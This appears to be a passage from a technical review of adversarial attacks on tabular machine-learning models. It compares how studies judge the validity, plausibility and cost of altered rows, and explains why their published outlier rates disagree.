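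Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, based their rules on how networks operate. Each protocol allows only certain services and connection flags. SSH, for example, runs over TCP, so a row that combines SSH with UDP is invalid even if each category column has exactly one active value. They ran seven attacks on NSL-KDD, a table of network connections, and up to 80.3% of an attack's adversarial rows were invalid. Removing the invalid rows reduced the measured severity of most attacks by 52% to 99.8%.

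These figures show how badly attacks that ignore the rules perform on network data, but not how vulnerable the models are, because the filter only discards rows and no attack tried to satisfy the rules. Four of the attacks produced no valid rows against a convolutional network, which Grini and colleagues take as a sign that complex models are more robust. The result could equally mean that these attacks are unsuited to the task, as LowProFool was on the phishing data.

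Later studies have adopted both approaches. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* used CAPGD and CAA, with the unaltered rows as a control. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) used CaFA. But *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, also from 2026, applies no protocol rules to its network data.

### Coherence and consistency

A row can obey the table's rules and still look odd. Itzhakev and colleagues (*Applied Soft Computing*, January 2026) repaired all their adversarial rows before judging them. They clipped each value to its valid range, rounded values in whole-number and category columns, restored columns that an attacker couldn't edit, and recalculated dependent columns. They then also measured coherence and consistency.

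A row is coherent if its values fit those of clean rows in the class the model predicted. To measure coherence, Itzhakev and colleagues counted how many adversarial rows an isolation forest flagged and how many an autoencoder flagged because it reconstructed them poorly. Consistency concerns how much each column contributed to the prediction, which they measured with SHAP values. A row is inconsistent if any column's contribution lies outside the range found among clean training rows of the predicted class.

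They attacked four tree-based models (XGBoost, LightGBM, gradient boosting and a random forest) on three datasets:

| Dataset | Rows | Columns | Columns an attacker can edit | Rows attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful users on Twitter | 4,971 | 115 | 109 | 182 |
| Intensive-care patients | 83,978 | 74 | 45 | 1,000 |
| Video transmission quality | 54,825 | 23 | 9 | 1,000 |

Two of the seven attacks repeatedly query the target model. The boundary attack starts from a random row that the model misclassifies and moves it towards the original, and HopSkipJump does the same with a more efficient search. The other five attacks build the row using a substitute neural network and then try it once on the target.

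The boundary attack fooled the models on at least 98.6% of the Twitter and intensive-care rows. The isolation forest flagged 100% of the attack's successful rows on the Twitter data and 95% to 97% on the intensive-care data. It flagged less than 5% of clean rows in every class of every dataset, a baseline that most of the attack studies lack. The repaired rows had valid values, but nearly all of them were implausible.

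One likely reason is the number of columns changed. On the Twitter data, the query-based attacks altered about 103 columns and the substitute-model attacks about seven. When the substitute-model attacks chose columns by importance, the forest flagged at most about 20% of their rows on the Twitter data, less than 30% on the intensive-care data and almost none on the video data. But these attacks succeeded less often, for instance on 16% to 49% of the intensive-care rows.

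The outlier rate also depends on the detector. On the Twitter data, the forest flagged every row from the boundary attack, while the autoencoder flagged only half, all from one class.

Checks for coherence and consistency often give different results. When the boundary attack targeted XGBoost on the Twitter data, the forest flagged all the successful rows, but only 26.4% had an unusual SHAP value. On the video data, one of the substitute-model attacks on gradient boosting produced unusual SHAP values in 90.3% of rows, but the forest flagged almost none. Because SHAP values depend on the model, a row can be inconsistent without being unrealistic.

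Itzhakev and colleagues also argue that SHAP ranges should be specific to each class. For HopSkipJump against the random forest on the video data, class-specific ranges raised the detection rate from 0% to 87.6%. Some increase is expected because the range for one class can't be wider than the range for all classes together. Narrower ranges can also flag more clean rows, but the comparison gives rates only for adversarial rows. In a few cases the class-specific rate is lower, for example 81.2% instead of 100%. This can't happen if both tests used the same rows and SHAP values.

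### AURORA: impossible values without a fixed budget

AURORA, a robustness tool by Silva and colleagues, can round columns after an attack and reduces the attack's score if the altered rows are too far from the originals. They demonstrated it on a CatBoost model that detects network attacks with 99.74% accuracy. The model uses two numeric columns (bytes sent and the longest gap between packets) and two categorical columns (the protocol and the state of the connection).

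They ran HopSkipJump on 1,000 rows in two versions. The unconstrained version treats every column as an ordinary number. The constrained version rounds the columns when the attack has finished, as in the earlier example of the clerk's repaired row. The table adds A2PM, an attack designed for tables that uses information about the distribution of the clean rows:

| | HopSkipJump, unconstrained | HopSkipJump, constrained | A2PM |
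|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions changed | 81.8% | 42.9% | 89.2% |
| After the distance penalty | 0.12% | 42.9% | 89.2% |
| Distance from the original rows | 147.22 | 4.0 | 2.05 |

The unconstrained version produced the values of up to 247,739 mentioned earlier, in columns that can hold only 0 or 1, because it had no information about which values were possible. A fixed budget can't be the cause, since HopSkipJump has none and tries to bring each row as close to the original as it can. A decision tree wouldn't rule out such values either, because a split at 0.5 sends 1 and 247,739 down the same branch.

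The penalty depends on a distance D and a threshold T. D adds the straight-line distance for the scaled numeric columns to the number of category columns that changed. Switching from one category to another changes two columns, so it counts as 2. The threshold is

T = 2 × (number of categorical features) + the sum of the numeric columns' absolute medians

With two categorical features, T was about 4.03 for the unconstrained attack. AURORA leaves the score unchanged if D is at most T, and reduces it to a tenth by the time D reaches 2T. Beyond that, it multiplies the score by

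T / (20 × (D − 1.5T))

The published figures fit a single factor, calculated from the median distance and applied to the whole batch. For the unconstrained attack, that factor is 4.03 / (20 × 141.2), or 0.0014, and 0.0014 times 81.8% is 0.12%. The 0.12% is therefore not the share of valid rows, which for 1,000 rows would have to be a multiple of 0.1%. A batch could keep its full score if 51% of its rows were valid and close to their originals and the other 49% were impossible.

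Impossible categories also have less effect on the penalty than we might expect. AURORA adds 0.81 to the distance for each invalid case, but only if the row is already over the threshold. If an attack's only change to a row was to activate a second protocol, D would be 1 and the row would count in full.

### Overstating and understating vulnerability

Counting impossible rows as successes overstates what an attack can do. Unconstrained HopSkipJump changed 81.8% of predictions, but probably very few of those changes involved a connection that could exist. When the attack had to produce valid categories, its success rate was about half as high.

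Discounting the impossible rows creates the opposite risk, because a rate of 0.12% might make the model look robust. A2PM changed 89.2% of predictions on the same 1,000 rows with no discount, more than unconstrained HopSkipJump did before its discount. The success rate of valid rows is only a lower limit on a model's vulnerability. Discarding bad rows lowers that limit without making the model safer, and a better attack can raise it.

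AURORA's overall scores show how large the error can be. The robustness score runs from 0 to 100 and is

100 − (targeted success + predictions changed + relative loss of accuracy) / 3

The first two rates include the distance penalty. In the worst case, which uses the most effective attack for each goal, the CatBoost model scored 73 ("robust") against the unconstrained attacks and 13 ("not robust") against A2PM and the constrained attacks. Silva and colleagues cite the higher score as an example of how unsuitable attacks can lead a user to misjudge a model.

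The score of 73 would have been 99.9 if AURORA had applied the penalty to all three terms. The 81.07% loss of accuracy enters the formula without that penalty and accounts for almost all of the 27 missing points.

The score of 13 comes from A2PM. Constrained HopSkipJump alone would give about 56. That may also be too favourable to the model, because the tool repairs the categories only at the end, which can undo the change that fooled the model. This affected the boundary attack more, and its rate fell from 68.8% to 9.4%. CAPGD avoids part of the problem by repairing the row at every step, and Silva and colleagues plan to try something similar.

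The low score could exaggerate the danger. A2PM could change the protocol and connection state, and the study doesn't test whether someone could make those changes to real traffic and still carry out the intended attack.

### Valid but implausible

A row for an applicant with 70 credit accounts, all still open, satisfies the rule that open accounts can't exceed total accounts, but a lender will rarely see such an applicant. The isolation forest used to test LCSA also flagged many of CaFA's rows as outliers.

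AURORA's example contains such rows. None of the 1,000 clean rows had the connection state CLO or URH, so each probably occurs in less than 0.3% of the data. After the constrained attack, every state appeared among the adversarial rows. The one-hot rule allows this because each row still has exactly one state.

The checks also treat each categorical feature separately. A row with the protocol UDP and the state "reset" would pass, although a reset is a TCP signal with no UDP equivalent. A rule that links protocols to states, like those Grini and colleagues used, would catch it.

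The threshold doesn't solve this problem, because it limits distance from the original row without considering how common the new row is. It allows a distance of 2 for each categorical feature, which is exactly the distance a switch of category adds, so no valid combination of categories can exceed it. The distance of 4.0 for constrained HopSkipJump suggests that a typical altered row had both a new protocol and a new connection state. In Adult, an attack could change all eight categorical features, including the clerk's occupation, education, marital status, race and sex, and those changes would not exceed the threshold.

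The numeric part of the threshold is also questionable, since a median describes where a column's values lie, not how much they vary. For example, a column that records the share of bills a customer pays late might have a median of 0.05. If it recorded the share paid on time instead, the median would be 0.95. The information would be the same, but the threshold would allow an attack 0.9 more distance on a scale from 0 to 1. Comparing each altered row with its nearest clean rows would avoid both problems, because a rare combination would be far from any real row, however close it was to the original.

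## When an implausible row still matters: attacker cost and adversarial training

A thief who gets a fraudulent payment approved has succeeded, however odd the payment looks beside the rest of the table. Counting every outlier as a failed attack would miss such successes. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, argue that attackers are limited by the cost of each change and the value of the result. Implausible rows may also be useful for defence, because training a model on impossible rows might still help it resist feasible attacks.

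### A budget in dollars

Kireev and colleagues describe a fraud detector that uses two columns, the amount of a payment and the device that sent it. It is unclear whether a change from $200 to $201 is imperceptible, and the question makes even less sense for a switch from an Android phone to an iPhone. Raising the amount from $200 to $2,000 is an obvious change, but it makes the theft more profitable.

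They replace the norm with a cost c(x, x′), the total price of turning row x into row x′. Each changed column adds its own price, and raising a value may cost more than lowering it. A cost-bounded attacker can use any row that fools the model and satisfies

c(x, x′) ≤ ε

where ε is now an amount of money. A gain-aware attacker also considers the gain g, which is what a successful row brings in, and wants a profit of at least τ:

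g(x′) − c(x, x′) ≥ τ

If the changes don't affect the gain, each row has its own budget of g(x) − τ, the gain minus the profit the attacker wants. An attacker who wants a profit of $10 would spend up to $5 changing a $15 payment and up to $190 changing a $200 payment.

Here is a made-up example that uses two of their prices. A detector rejects a payment with stolen card details, but would accept it after either of these changes:

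| Change | Share of payments with the new value | Cost | Profit on $15 | Profit on $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare email domain | 0.1% | $0.20 | $14.80 | $199.80 |
| Common card type | 70% | $20 | −$5 | $180 |

Both changes switch one category, so they are the same size in either norm. But the rare domain adds 999 to the squared Mahalanobis distance, while the common card type adds only 0.4. An outlier test would therefore reject the row that is cheap for the attacker to produce and accept the one that loses the attacker money on a $15 payment.

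Kireev and colleagues suggest reducing the gain by the expected loss from detection. If a thief who is caught loses only the $15 payment, using the rare domain remains profitable unless the shop's checks stop almost 99% of such payments. Plausibility still matters here, but only as far as it affects the chance that the shop's checks stop the row.

They also drop the requirement that the row's true class stay the same. This is reasonable for fraud, since a payment with a stolen card is fraudulent whatever device sends it. It is less convincing for loans, since an applicant whose income really rises may deserve approval.

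### What the attacks earned

The study used three datasets: 3,400 Twitter accounts, about 600,000 online payments (IEEE-CIS) and 300,000 loan applications (HomeCredit). For payments, the attacker could change the device for $0.10, the email domain for $0.20 and the card type for $20. Loan applicants could change 28 of 33 columns, at prices from $0.10 for the hour of the application to $1,000 for education level. Raising an external credit score from 0.5 to 0.75 cost as much as raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 because each step closed half the gap to the maximum, although the two changes are unequal under any ordinary norm.

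The attack changes one column at a time and picks the change that moves the model's score furthest per dollar. Against TabNet, it fooled the model on nearly every payment and earned an average of $125. On the loan data, the average profit was $400,000 to $600,000, but this assumes the borrower repaid none of the loan. These results are based on models and prices from 2022, so they are weak evidence of what an attacker could earn today.

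Kireev and colleagues blanked out every column that the attacker could change, as a baseline for their defences. Accuracy fell only from 77.5% to 77.3% on the Twitter data, so no further defence was needed there. It fell from 75.5% to 68.5% on the payments data and from 68.0% to 55.6% on the loans data.

Adversarial training adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data. On those two datasets, cost-bounded attackers had substantial success against a model trained this way only if they spent more than the budget it was trained against. Training against a $30 budget on the payment data reduced accuracy so much that blanking out the columns was the better choice. This makes sense because changing all three columns costs only $20.30, so a model that resists a $30 attacker can't rely on any of them.

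A single budget for all rows worked less well against attackers who weighed cost against gain. On the loan data, it gave little protection, and one setting increased the attackers' profit. Training with a separate budget for each row helped against both kinds of attacker. When the researchers assumed attackers wanted at least $1 million in profit, the attack success rate on loans fell by 40% with no loss of accuracy, presumably because the training concentrated on the largest loans.

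The defender has to estimate the attacker's prices, but a lower bound is enough, because a model that is safe at the assumed prices is also safe at higher ones. Ben-Tov and colleagues avoid the estimate in CaFA by combining the number of changed columns with the largest change in standardised units. This works on any table, but a new email domain and a new card each count as one changed column, so the measure doesn't reflect which change is worth paying for.

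### Training on rows that could not exist

In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) found that realistic adversarial examples took 4 to 22,650 times as long to produce as unrealistic ones. They used seven datasets from three domains to test whether training a model on unrealistic examples protects it against realistic ones.

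For botnet traffic, the unrealistic attack was PGD and the realistic one was FENCE, which keeps related columns consistent. For Windows malware, the realistic attack was AIMED, which modifies the program itself and checks in an isolated environment that it still works. For text, the unrealistic attack introduced misspellings and the realistic one, TextFooler, substituted synonyms. The table shows accuracy under the realistic attack, in per cent:

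| Task | Ordinary training | Trained on unrealistic examples | Trained on realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neris botnet | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Rbot botnet | 84.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Virut botnet | 70.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Windows malware (PGD as the unrealistic attack) | 76.3 | 76.8 | 95.2 |
| Film reviews | 5.5 | 9.3 | 17.7 |

Satisfying the known rules was neither necessary nor sufficient for examples to be useful in training. None of the PGD examples for botnet traffic satisfied them, yet training on these examples protected the model as well as training on FENCE's did. On malware, examples from PGD and from MOEVA, the evolutionary attack, barely helped, although all of MOEVA's satisfied the known rules. Accuracy after training on MOEVA's examples was 75.8%. Increasing the number of examples from 1,500 to 6,000 made no difference.

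Dyrmishi and colleagues attribute the difference to where the attacks move the rows. They compared the directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two changes in the same direction and 0 for changes at right angles. The average similarity between PGD and FENCE was 0.88 to 0.97, and on Neris both attacks changed the same column most, the bytes sent through port 443. On malware, the similarity between each unrealistic attack and AIMED was only 0.39.

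AIMED also moved its files much further, by an average of 42 times the distance from the original to the nearest correctly classified harmless file, compared with 0.02 times for PGD. The paper lists standard deviations of 0 for AIMED and 629 for MOEVA, which look swapped, since MOEVA's average was only 0.02. A few extreme files therefore probably dominate AIMED's average.

The malware result doesn't isolate the effect of realism, because the unrealistic examples also involved much smaller changes, and the researchers generated the PGD examples on a neural network but used them to train a random forest. "Unrealistic" also means something different here from "outlier", since the study checked whether rows obeyed rules or came from working programs, not how common such rows were.

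*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) also reports mixed results, for a Windows malware detector that represents each file as an image. Training on examples perturbed by PGD reduced PGD's success rate from 100% to as little as 3.2%, but did not consistently protect against an attack that modifies the program itself. Training on modified programs reduced that attack's success rate from 13% to about 5%, but PGD still succeeded every time.

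*FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result on LCLD, the loan dataset. It uses PR-AUC, which measures how well a model ranks rare positive cases above the rest and is 1 for a perfect ranking. Under an attack that obeyed the rules, adversarial training raised a neural network's PR-AUC from 0.105 to 0.316, about the same as the ordinary model's 0.308 without an attack. The training examples apparently came from a version of CAPGD without rule repairs, which produced valid rows only 0.1% of the time. If so, the result resembles the botnet case, in that both attacks use gradients and probably push rows in similar directions.

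### When someone checks the rows

Zeng and colleagues also make the case for realism. A bank can reject an invalid record before its model sees it, so a prediction on that record costs the bank nothing. They compared three ways to count valid rows that changed a neural network's prediction, each averaged over three runs with a budget of 0.1:

| Dataset | Remove invalid rows after the attack | Repair rows during the attack | Repair rows and freeze columns the attacker can't edit |
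|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD (loans) | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| IEEE-CIS (payments) | 0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Sparkov (simulated payments) | 0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

On LCLD, removing invalid rows after the attack would make the model look almost invulnerable. On IEEE-CIS, the model relies mostly on columns the attacker can't control, so freezing them removes most of the threat.

The low counts for payments still leave out some cheap attacks. A budget of 0.1 is too small to switch a category, so the attack can't choose another device or email domain. Kireev and colleagues priced those changes at 10 and 20 cents on the same dataset. Zeng and colleagues call their budget a stress test and recommend that future work base budgets on money and attacker cost.

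Implausible rows can also mislead a bank that uses robustness scores to choose a model. Under Square Attack, which queries the model without using gradients, the neural network had the best PR-AUC on IEEE-CIS (0.109, against 0.037 for XGBoost). With invalid rows removed, XGBoost was best (0.548, against 0.432 for the neural network). But the neural network scored 0.433 with no attack, so the second ranking mostly reflects how well the models perform when they aren't attacked. Neither ranking shows which model would do better against an attacker who builds valid rows from the start.

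Screening for unusual values is harder than rejecting invalid ones. Zeng and colleagues tried limiting each numeric column to three standard deviations from its mean. This gave no benefit on LCLD and lowered PR-AUC on both payment datasets. An attack that moves a column by at most 0.1 standard deviations will rarely cross that limit, so we can conclude little from this test about screening against larger changes.

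A stronger screen, such as an isolation forest, could stop many of the outliers described earlier, but it would also flag genuine customers. In the benchmark's card-fraud dataset, 0.17% of payments are fraudulent. Among 100,000 payments, a screen that flags 5% of legitimate ones would stop about 5,000 of them to catch at most 170 frauds. A bank that can't handle so many false alarms may let unusual rows through.

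### Which uses need plausible rows

In the 2025 review by Dyrmishi and colleagues, all 53 studies of tabular attacks measured how well their attack worked, and 44 considered whether its rows were feasible. Only 11 considered plausibility, and 37 didn't mention it. The count of 11 may be too high, since two of those studies only rounded values to whole numbers and kept them within a range, which are checks of rule validity.

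Another five studies, including one by Kireev and colleagues, acknowledged plausibility but questioned how strictly it should apply. Another of the five argues that researchers should judge the original object, such as a web page, because a large change in a column may make no noticeable difference to the page. The review found no consensus and leaves open whether feasibility is part of plausibility or a separate requirement.

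Where someone checks incoming rows, an estimate of real risk must account for plausibility. It should use the share of adversarial rows that would pass those checks. A researcher's outlier rate roughly indicates this share only if the checks resemble the researcher's test. AURORA's distance penalty has the same limitation. The estimate must also include the attacker's costs, because a plausible row that costs more than it earns poses little threat. Of the 53 studies, the review singles out only one that measured success by the money a bank lost.

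A comparison of training methods doesn't need plausible examples if it draws conclusions only about the attack it tests. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) attacks the same columns under every training method to study how fairness limits affect robustness, and it explicitly does not claim that the changes are meaningful or achievable in practice. Adversarial training can also use implausible examples, but a separate test with realistic attacks has to show that they help.

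Worst-case guarantees should cover implausible inputs if an attacker can produce them. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) defines a detector as robust if, whenever it flags a program, it also flags every version reachable through a given set of modifications. In malware detection, attackers can change almost any column by adding useless sections or system calls to a program. The result may look unlike any ordinary program and still do damage, so a guarantee limited to typical programs would not protect against it.

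## Why studies of the same dataset disagree

FGSM and PGD produced no outliers on Electricity, a table of Australian power-market data, when He, Stevens and colleagues ran them with a budget of 0.5. In TabAttackBench, attacks of the same kind with a smaller budget of 0.3 had outlier rates of 64% to 100% on the same table. The benchmark's text reports 60% to 88%, which mostly reflects a budget of 0.1 for the neural networks. Zhipeng He is the first author of both papers, and both include a perceptron and a TabTransformer, so different research habits are unlikely to explain the gap.

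### Electricity: why 0.3 is the larger budget

| | TabAttackBench | He, Stevens and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling of numeric columns | Min-max | Z-score |
| Budget | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Day of the week | Seven one-hot columns | Integer code with an embedding |
| Distance measured on | 14 encoded columns | 8-number latent code |
| Limit on the distance | 4.9 | 15.5 as printed, 3.9 if corrected |
| FGSM outlier rate, perceptron | 78% | 0% |
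| FGSM outlier rate, TabTransformer | 100% | 0% |

Scaling probably explains most of the gap. To convert a min-max budget into standard deviations, we divide it by the column's standard deviation after min-max scaling. Harries, Gama and Bifet (2014), in *electricity*, the dataset's page on the OpenML repository, summarise these standard deviations for the seven numeric columns:

| Column | Standard deviation after min-max scaling | Budget of 0.3, in standard deviations | Budget of 0.1, in standard deviations | Half a standard deviation, as a share of the range |
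|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowest | 0.01 | 30 | 10 | 0.5% |
| First quartile | 0.04 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 2% |
| Median | 0.15 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 7.5% |
| Third quartile | 0.29 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 14.5% |
| Widest | 0.34 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 17% |

The budget of 0.3 therefore allows a larger step than the budget of 0.5 in every numeric column. The step is almost twice as large in the widest column and about 60 times as large in the narrowest. The reported success rates are consistent with this difference, since FGSM fooled the models of He, Stevens and colleagues on only 55% to 60% of Electricity rows, while TabAttackBench describes success on the same table as notably high for every attack.

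The narrowest column is probably the electricity price in the state of Victoria. A few extreme prices stretch its range to about 100 standard deviations, and the first rows of the file have a value of 0.0035 on the scale from 0 to 1. With a budget of 0.3, FGSM either raises such a price to about 0.30, about 30 standard deviations above the mean, or lowers it to 0, where clipping stops it. A row with a raised price has a Mahalanobis distance of at least about 30, far above the limit of 4.9, so the test should flag every such row, even with a budget of 0.1. With the z-scored budget, the same price would rise only to about 0.0085.

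The benchmark's outlier rate on Electricity may thus be little more than the share of rows in which the attack raised a price. When the attack targets logistic regression, the direction of each change depends on the row's class. The larger class has 57.5% of the rows, which is not far from the outlier rate of 64%. Neither paper reports the direction of the changes, but rerunning the public code would show it.

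The benchmark's sensitivity score, which is meant to express changes in standard deviations, doesn't help explain why the studies disagree. For the neural networks on Electricity, the score is 0.13 to 0.19 under FGSM, BIM and PGD. The budget of 0.1 for these attacks is at least 0.29 standard deviations in every numeric column, so the published scores can't be average changes in standard deviations unless clipping removed much of the step.

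### Dates that don't exist

The zeros have a problem of their own. According to *Real World Data Sets are Messy* (2023), an analysis of this dataset, the file's creators wrote each date as a six-digit number, such as 970626 for 26 June 1997, before scaling it. The dates therefore form three clusters, one per year, with wide gaps between them. (The analysis also found 27 days with the day and month swapped and one day that appears twice. It recommends ignoring the date and weekday columns altogether.)

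The date column has the widest spread, and half a standard deviation is about 3,840 in its six-digit code. An upward FGSM step of that size changes 960507 (7 May 1996) to roughly 964349, the 49th day of the 43rd month. From any other date in the file, the step also lands in a gap between valid dates or outside the range. The test flagged none of the altered rows, even though practically all of them have impossible dates if FGSM changed the date, which it does unless the gradient is exactly zero.

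A Mahalanobis test on the columns would also miss a value between clusters, because such a value isn't far from the mean. To avoid the problem, someone comparing the two studies should remove the date column before rerunning either attack.

### The other candidate causes

The weekday encoding can't explain the gap for the neural networks. In TabAttackBench, FGSM left all seven weekday columns unchanged when it attacked the neural networks, and the outlier rates were still 78% to 100%. Against logistic regression, FGSM did change weekday columns, and the outlier rate was lower.

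The latent-space test and its possibly lenient limit remain plausible secondary causes. Half a standard deviation in each of seven uncorrelated columns adds only 1.75 to the squared distance, and the earlier Gaussian estimate for a table this narrow was an outlier rate of about 13%. Scaling alone could therefore explain a fall from around 80% to near 13%, but it doesn't easily explain exactly zero outliers among 298 successful rows. A researcher could look for the cause by scoring the same altered rows on both the columns and the latent code, using each of the two limits.

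On the Adult dataset, FGSM's outlier rates against the perceptron are similar in two studies, but only by coincidence. The rate is 73% in the benchmark and 78% in the study by He, Stevens and colleagues. The two studies used different outlier tests, and the benchmark's step was about three times as large for age, five times for working hours and eight times for capital gain. The PGD rates differ much more, at 39% in one study and 78% in the other.

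### Phishing: one source, two tables

He, Stevens and colleagues call their phishing table Phishing and Zhou and colleagues call theirs URL, but both cite the collection that Hannousse and Yahiouche published in 2021, and both have 11,430 rows. Almost everything after that differs:

| | He, Stevens and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Columns | 86 | 63 |
| Scaling | Z-scores, with yes/no columns as 0 and 1 | 0 to 1 |
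| Rows attacked | 500 test rows | Malicious addresses |
| Models | Perceptron, soft tree, TabTransformer | TabTransformer, TabNet, RLN, STG, VIME |
| Limits on the autoencoder attack | None fixed | l2 budget of 0.5 and a likelihood budget |
| Test | Mahalanobis distance on the latent code | Isolation forest |
| Outlier rate, autoencoder attack | 8.1% to 17.8% | 48.1%, all models pooled |
| Outlier rate, PGD | 100% | 70.2% |

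The extra limits in the second study make its higher outlier rate more surprising. An altered row that exceeded either budget counted as a failure, so the forest was applied only to rows that had stayed fairly close to the original and hadn't lost too much likelihood. If that selection had any effect, we would expect it to lower the outlier rate.

The difference could come from the mix of models, since only TabTransformer appears in both studies. Its outlier rate in the first was 16.9%, and judging by the losses in accuracy, it contributed about 28% of the attack's successful rows in the second. If the forest also flagged 16.9% of those rows, it must have flagged about 60% of the rows from the other four models, which is possible but more than three times the highest rate in the original study.

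The clean rate is missing, so part of the 48.1% could also be rows that the forest would have flagged before any attack. Zhou and colleagues say they trained the forest on "benign" data, which most likely means unaltered rows. If it meant legitimate websites, the training data contained no phishing sites, and the forest might flag many of them even without an attack. But the same forest flagged only 19.4% of the rows from LCSA, the attack that follows dependencies between columns. Unless LCSA made rows look more ordinary than they were before, the clean rate doesn't explain most of the autoencoder attack's 48.1%.

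A stricter threshold would raise the rates for both attacks, but PGD's rate went down. The two tests may therefore rank rows differently, as one would expect if the latent test is biased towards the attack that shares its autoencoder. This evidence is suggestive at best, because PGD also ran with a different budget in each study. Running both tests on the same altered rows would give much stronger evidence and require no new attack.

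### How much depends on the dataset, the test and the model

In the study by He, Stevens and colleagues, the outlier rate depends far more on the dataset than on the model. Differences between the six tables account for 93% of the variance in the 18 outlier rates for FGSM, 96% for PGD and 92% for the autoencoder attack. For FGSM and PGD, nearly all the remaining variance comes from German, the small table of loan applicants.

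These shares are so high partly because some tables have rates of 0% and others 100%, whatever the model. The table matters less in TabAttackBench's results for Adult and Electricity. At a budget of 0.3, the two tables have similar average rates for FGSM, and the difference between them accounts for only 9% of the variance in the eight rates. The model accounts for more, alone or in combination with the table.

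The effect of the outlier test is harder to measure because it requires running two tests on the same altered rows. In the clearest case, Itzhakev and colleagues ran an isolation forest and an autoencoder on the successful rows from the boundary attack on their Twitter data. The isolation forest flagged all of these rows, and the autoencoder flagged half.

| What changes | What stays the same | Largest contrast |
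|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Attack, nominal budget, type of model and test | 0% to 100% (FGSM, perceptron) |
| Test | The altered rows | 50% to 100% (boundary attack, Twitter data) |
| Model | Dataset, attack, budget and test | 25.6% to 88.1% (FGSM, German) |

The dataset clearly has the largest effect on outlier rates. Ranking the test second and the model third is a judgement, because the largest difference between models is bigger than the largest difference between tests. But that difference between models is exceptional. In four of the six tables, changing the model moved FGSM's outlier rate by less than one percentage point. Changing the test moved it by 50 points in the one clear comparison available.

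The property of a dataset that matters is much harder to identify. Skew has a large effect after min-max scaling, as the Victorian price shows, and a smaller one after z-scoring, because the step no longer depends on the most extreme value. Z-scoring would not help in the same way with rare yes/no columns. In a column where 1% of the values are 1, it would shrink the step from 0.5 to 0.05, but rounding would erase a step that small, and an attack that did switch the value would still produce an outlier.

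No study here varied correlation or the number of columns in isolation. Among the benchmark's numeric tables, phoneme has the fewest columns and some of the lowest outlier rates. MiniBooNE has 50 columns and high outlier rates, with even the Carlini–Wagner attack reaching 79%. But these tables differ in many ways besides width. The two wine tables have the same 11 columns, yet with a budget of 0.3 on both, BIM's outlier rate against TabTransformer was 82% on red wine and at least 98% on white.

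A researcher could isolate the effect of correlations between columns by shuffling each column separately within each class. Shuffling a column keeps its spread and skew but breaks most of its correlations with other columns. Retraining the model and repeating the attack on the shuffled table would show how much the correlations had mattered. Deleting columns at random would similarly test the effect of the number of columns.

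The published designs support comparisons between models on one dataset, and between attacks that face the same test at stated budgets. These comparisons need some care because the rates cover only the rows where an attack succeeded, and those rows differ between models and between attacks. The designs also show that rates vary enormously between datasets, but not why. They don't support ranking two attacks by outlier rates from different papers.

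### Tree ensembles

Both studies of Electricity used attacks that need gradients, so neither included boosted trees or random forests. *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (2024) explains that each fork in a tree only checks whether one column is below a split value. An attack on trees can therefore use very small steps, and moving a value further has no effect on the prediction unless it crosses another split.

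Tree models have long been known to be vulnerable to adversarial examples. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2015) introduced an exact and an approximate method for finding them, and showed that both boosted trees and random forests were extremely easy to fool on handwritten digits. According to *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, most later methods assume two classes, so they couldn't be used directly on PenDigits or Covertype, which have more.

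Outlier rates for tree-based models are scarce. Itzhakev and colleagues report them for four such models. For the boundary attack on intensive-care data, the rates ranged only from 95% to 97% across the four, perhaps because the attack changes so many columns that differences between the models have little effect. Zhou and colleagues report only accuracy for XGBoost and LightGBM.

### Tabular foundation models

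Published work on foundation models such as TabPFN and TabICL, which take labelled rows as context, focuses on accuracy under attack. It does not yet seem to report outlier rates for these attacks.

*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* found that attackers can use these models to create altered rows that transfer to random forests and XGBoost and, to a lesser extent, to other neural networks for tables. The paper also proposes a defence that gradually replaces rows in the context with attacked versions and leaves the model's weights unchanged. It is safer to estimate the centre and covariance for an outlier test from the original rows, because the attacked rows in the modified context would widen the estimate of normal data and could make new attacks look ordinary.

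*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compared TabPFN with XGBoost on 49 classification datasets, both on clean data and under eight kinds of interference. Under hub poisoning, TabPFN's average score fell from 0.854 to 0.828, and XGBoost's from 0.828 to 0.782. TabPFN had the higher average in all nine conditions, although the confidence interval for the difference includes zero in one of them, a rank transformation. These scores measure the models' performance, not whether the altered rows resemble real ones.

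The 2026 study *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* would be a convenient place to start. It already standardises its columns, so its budgets of up to 0.5 are measured in standard deviations, and it includes random noise as a control. Adding an outlier test for the clean, noisy and attacked rows would give three outlier rates on the same scale.

### What a comparable report would state

Most of the detective work above would be unnecessary if each study gave the following details with its outlier rates:

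- **Scaling and encoding.** This includes the treatment of yes/no columns, any clipping or rounding, and the columns that the attack could change.
- **The budget in standard deviations for each column.** For Electricity at 0.3, the entry would read "0.9 to 30, median 2.0". For an attack without a fixed budget, the study can give the average and largest change in each column instead.
- **The test and the space in which it measures distance.** For a Mahalanobis test, readers need the limit, the rows behind the centre and covariance, and the repair for a matrix without an inverse. For an isolation forest, they need the training rows and the threshold.
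- **The clean outlier rate.** The most useful version applies the same test to the same rows before the attack. A rate for the whole test set is a helpful addition, particularly if the attack targets a rare class.
- **The rows behind each percentage.** An outlier rate among successful attacks can differ greatly from a rate among all attacked rows, and rows that the model misclassified from the start belong in a separate count.
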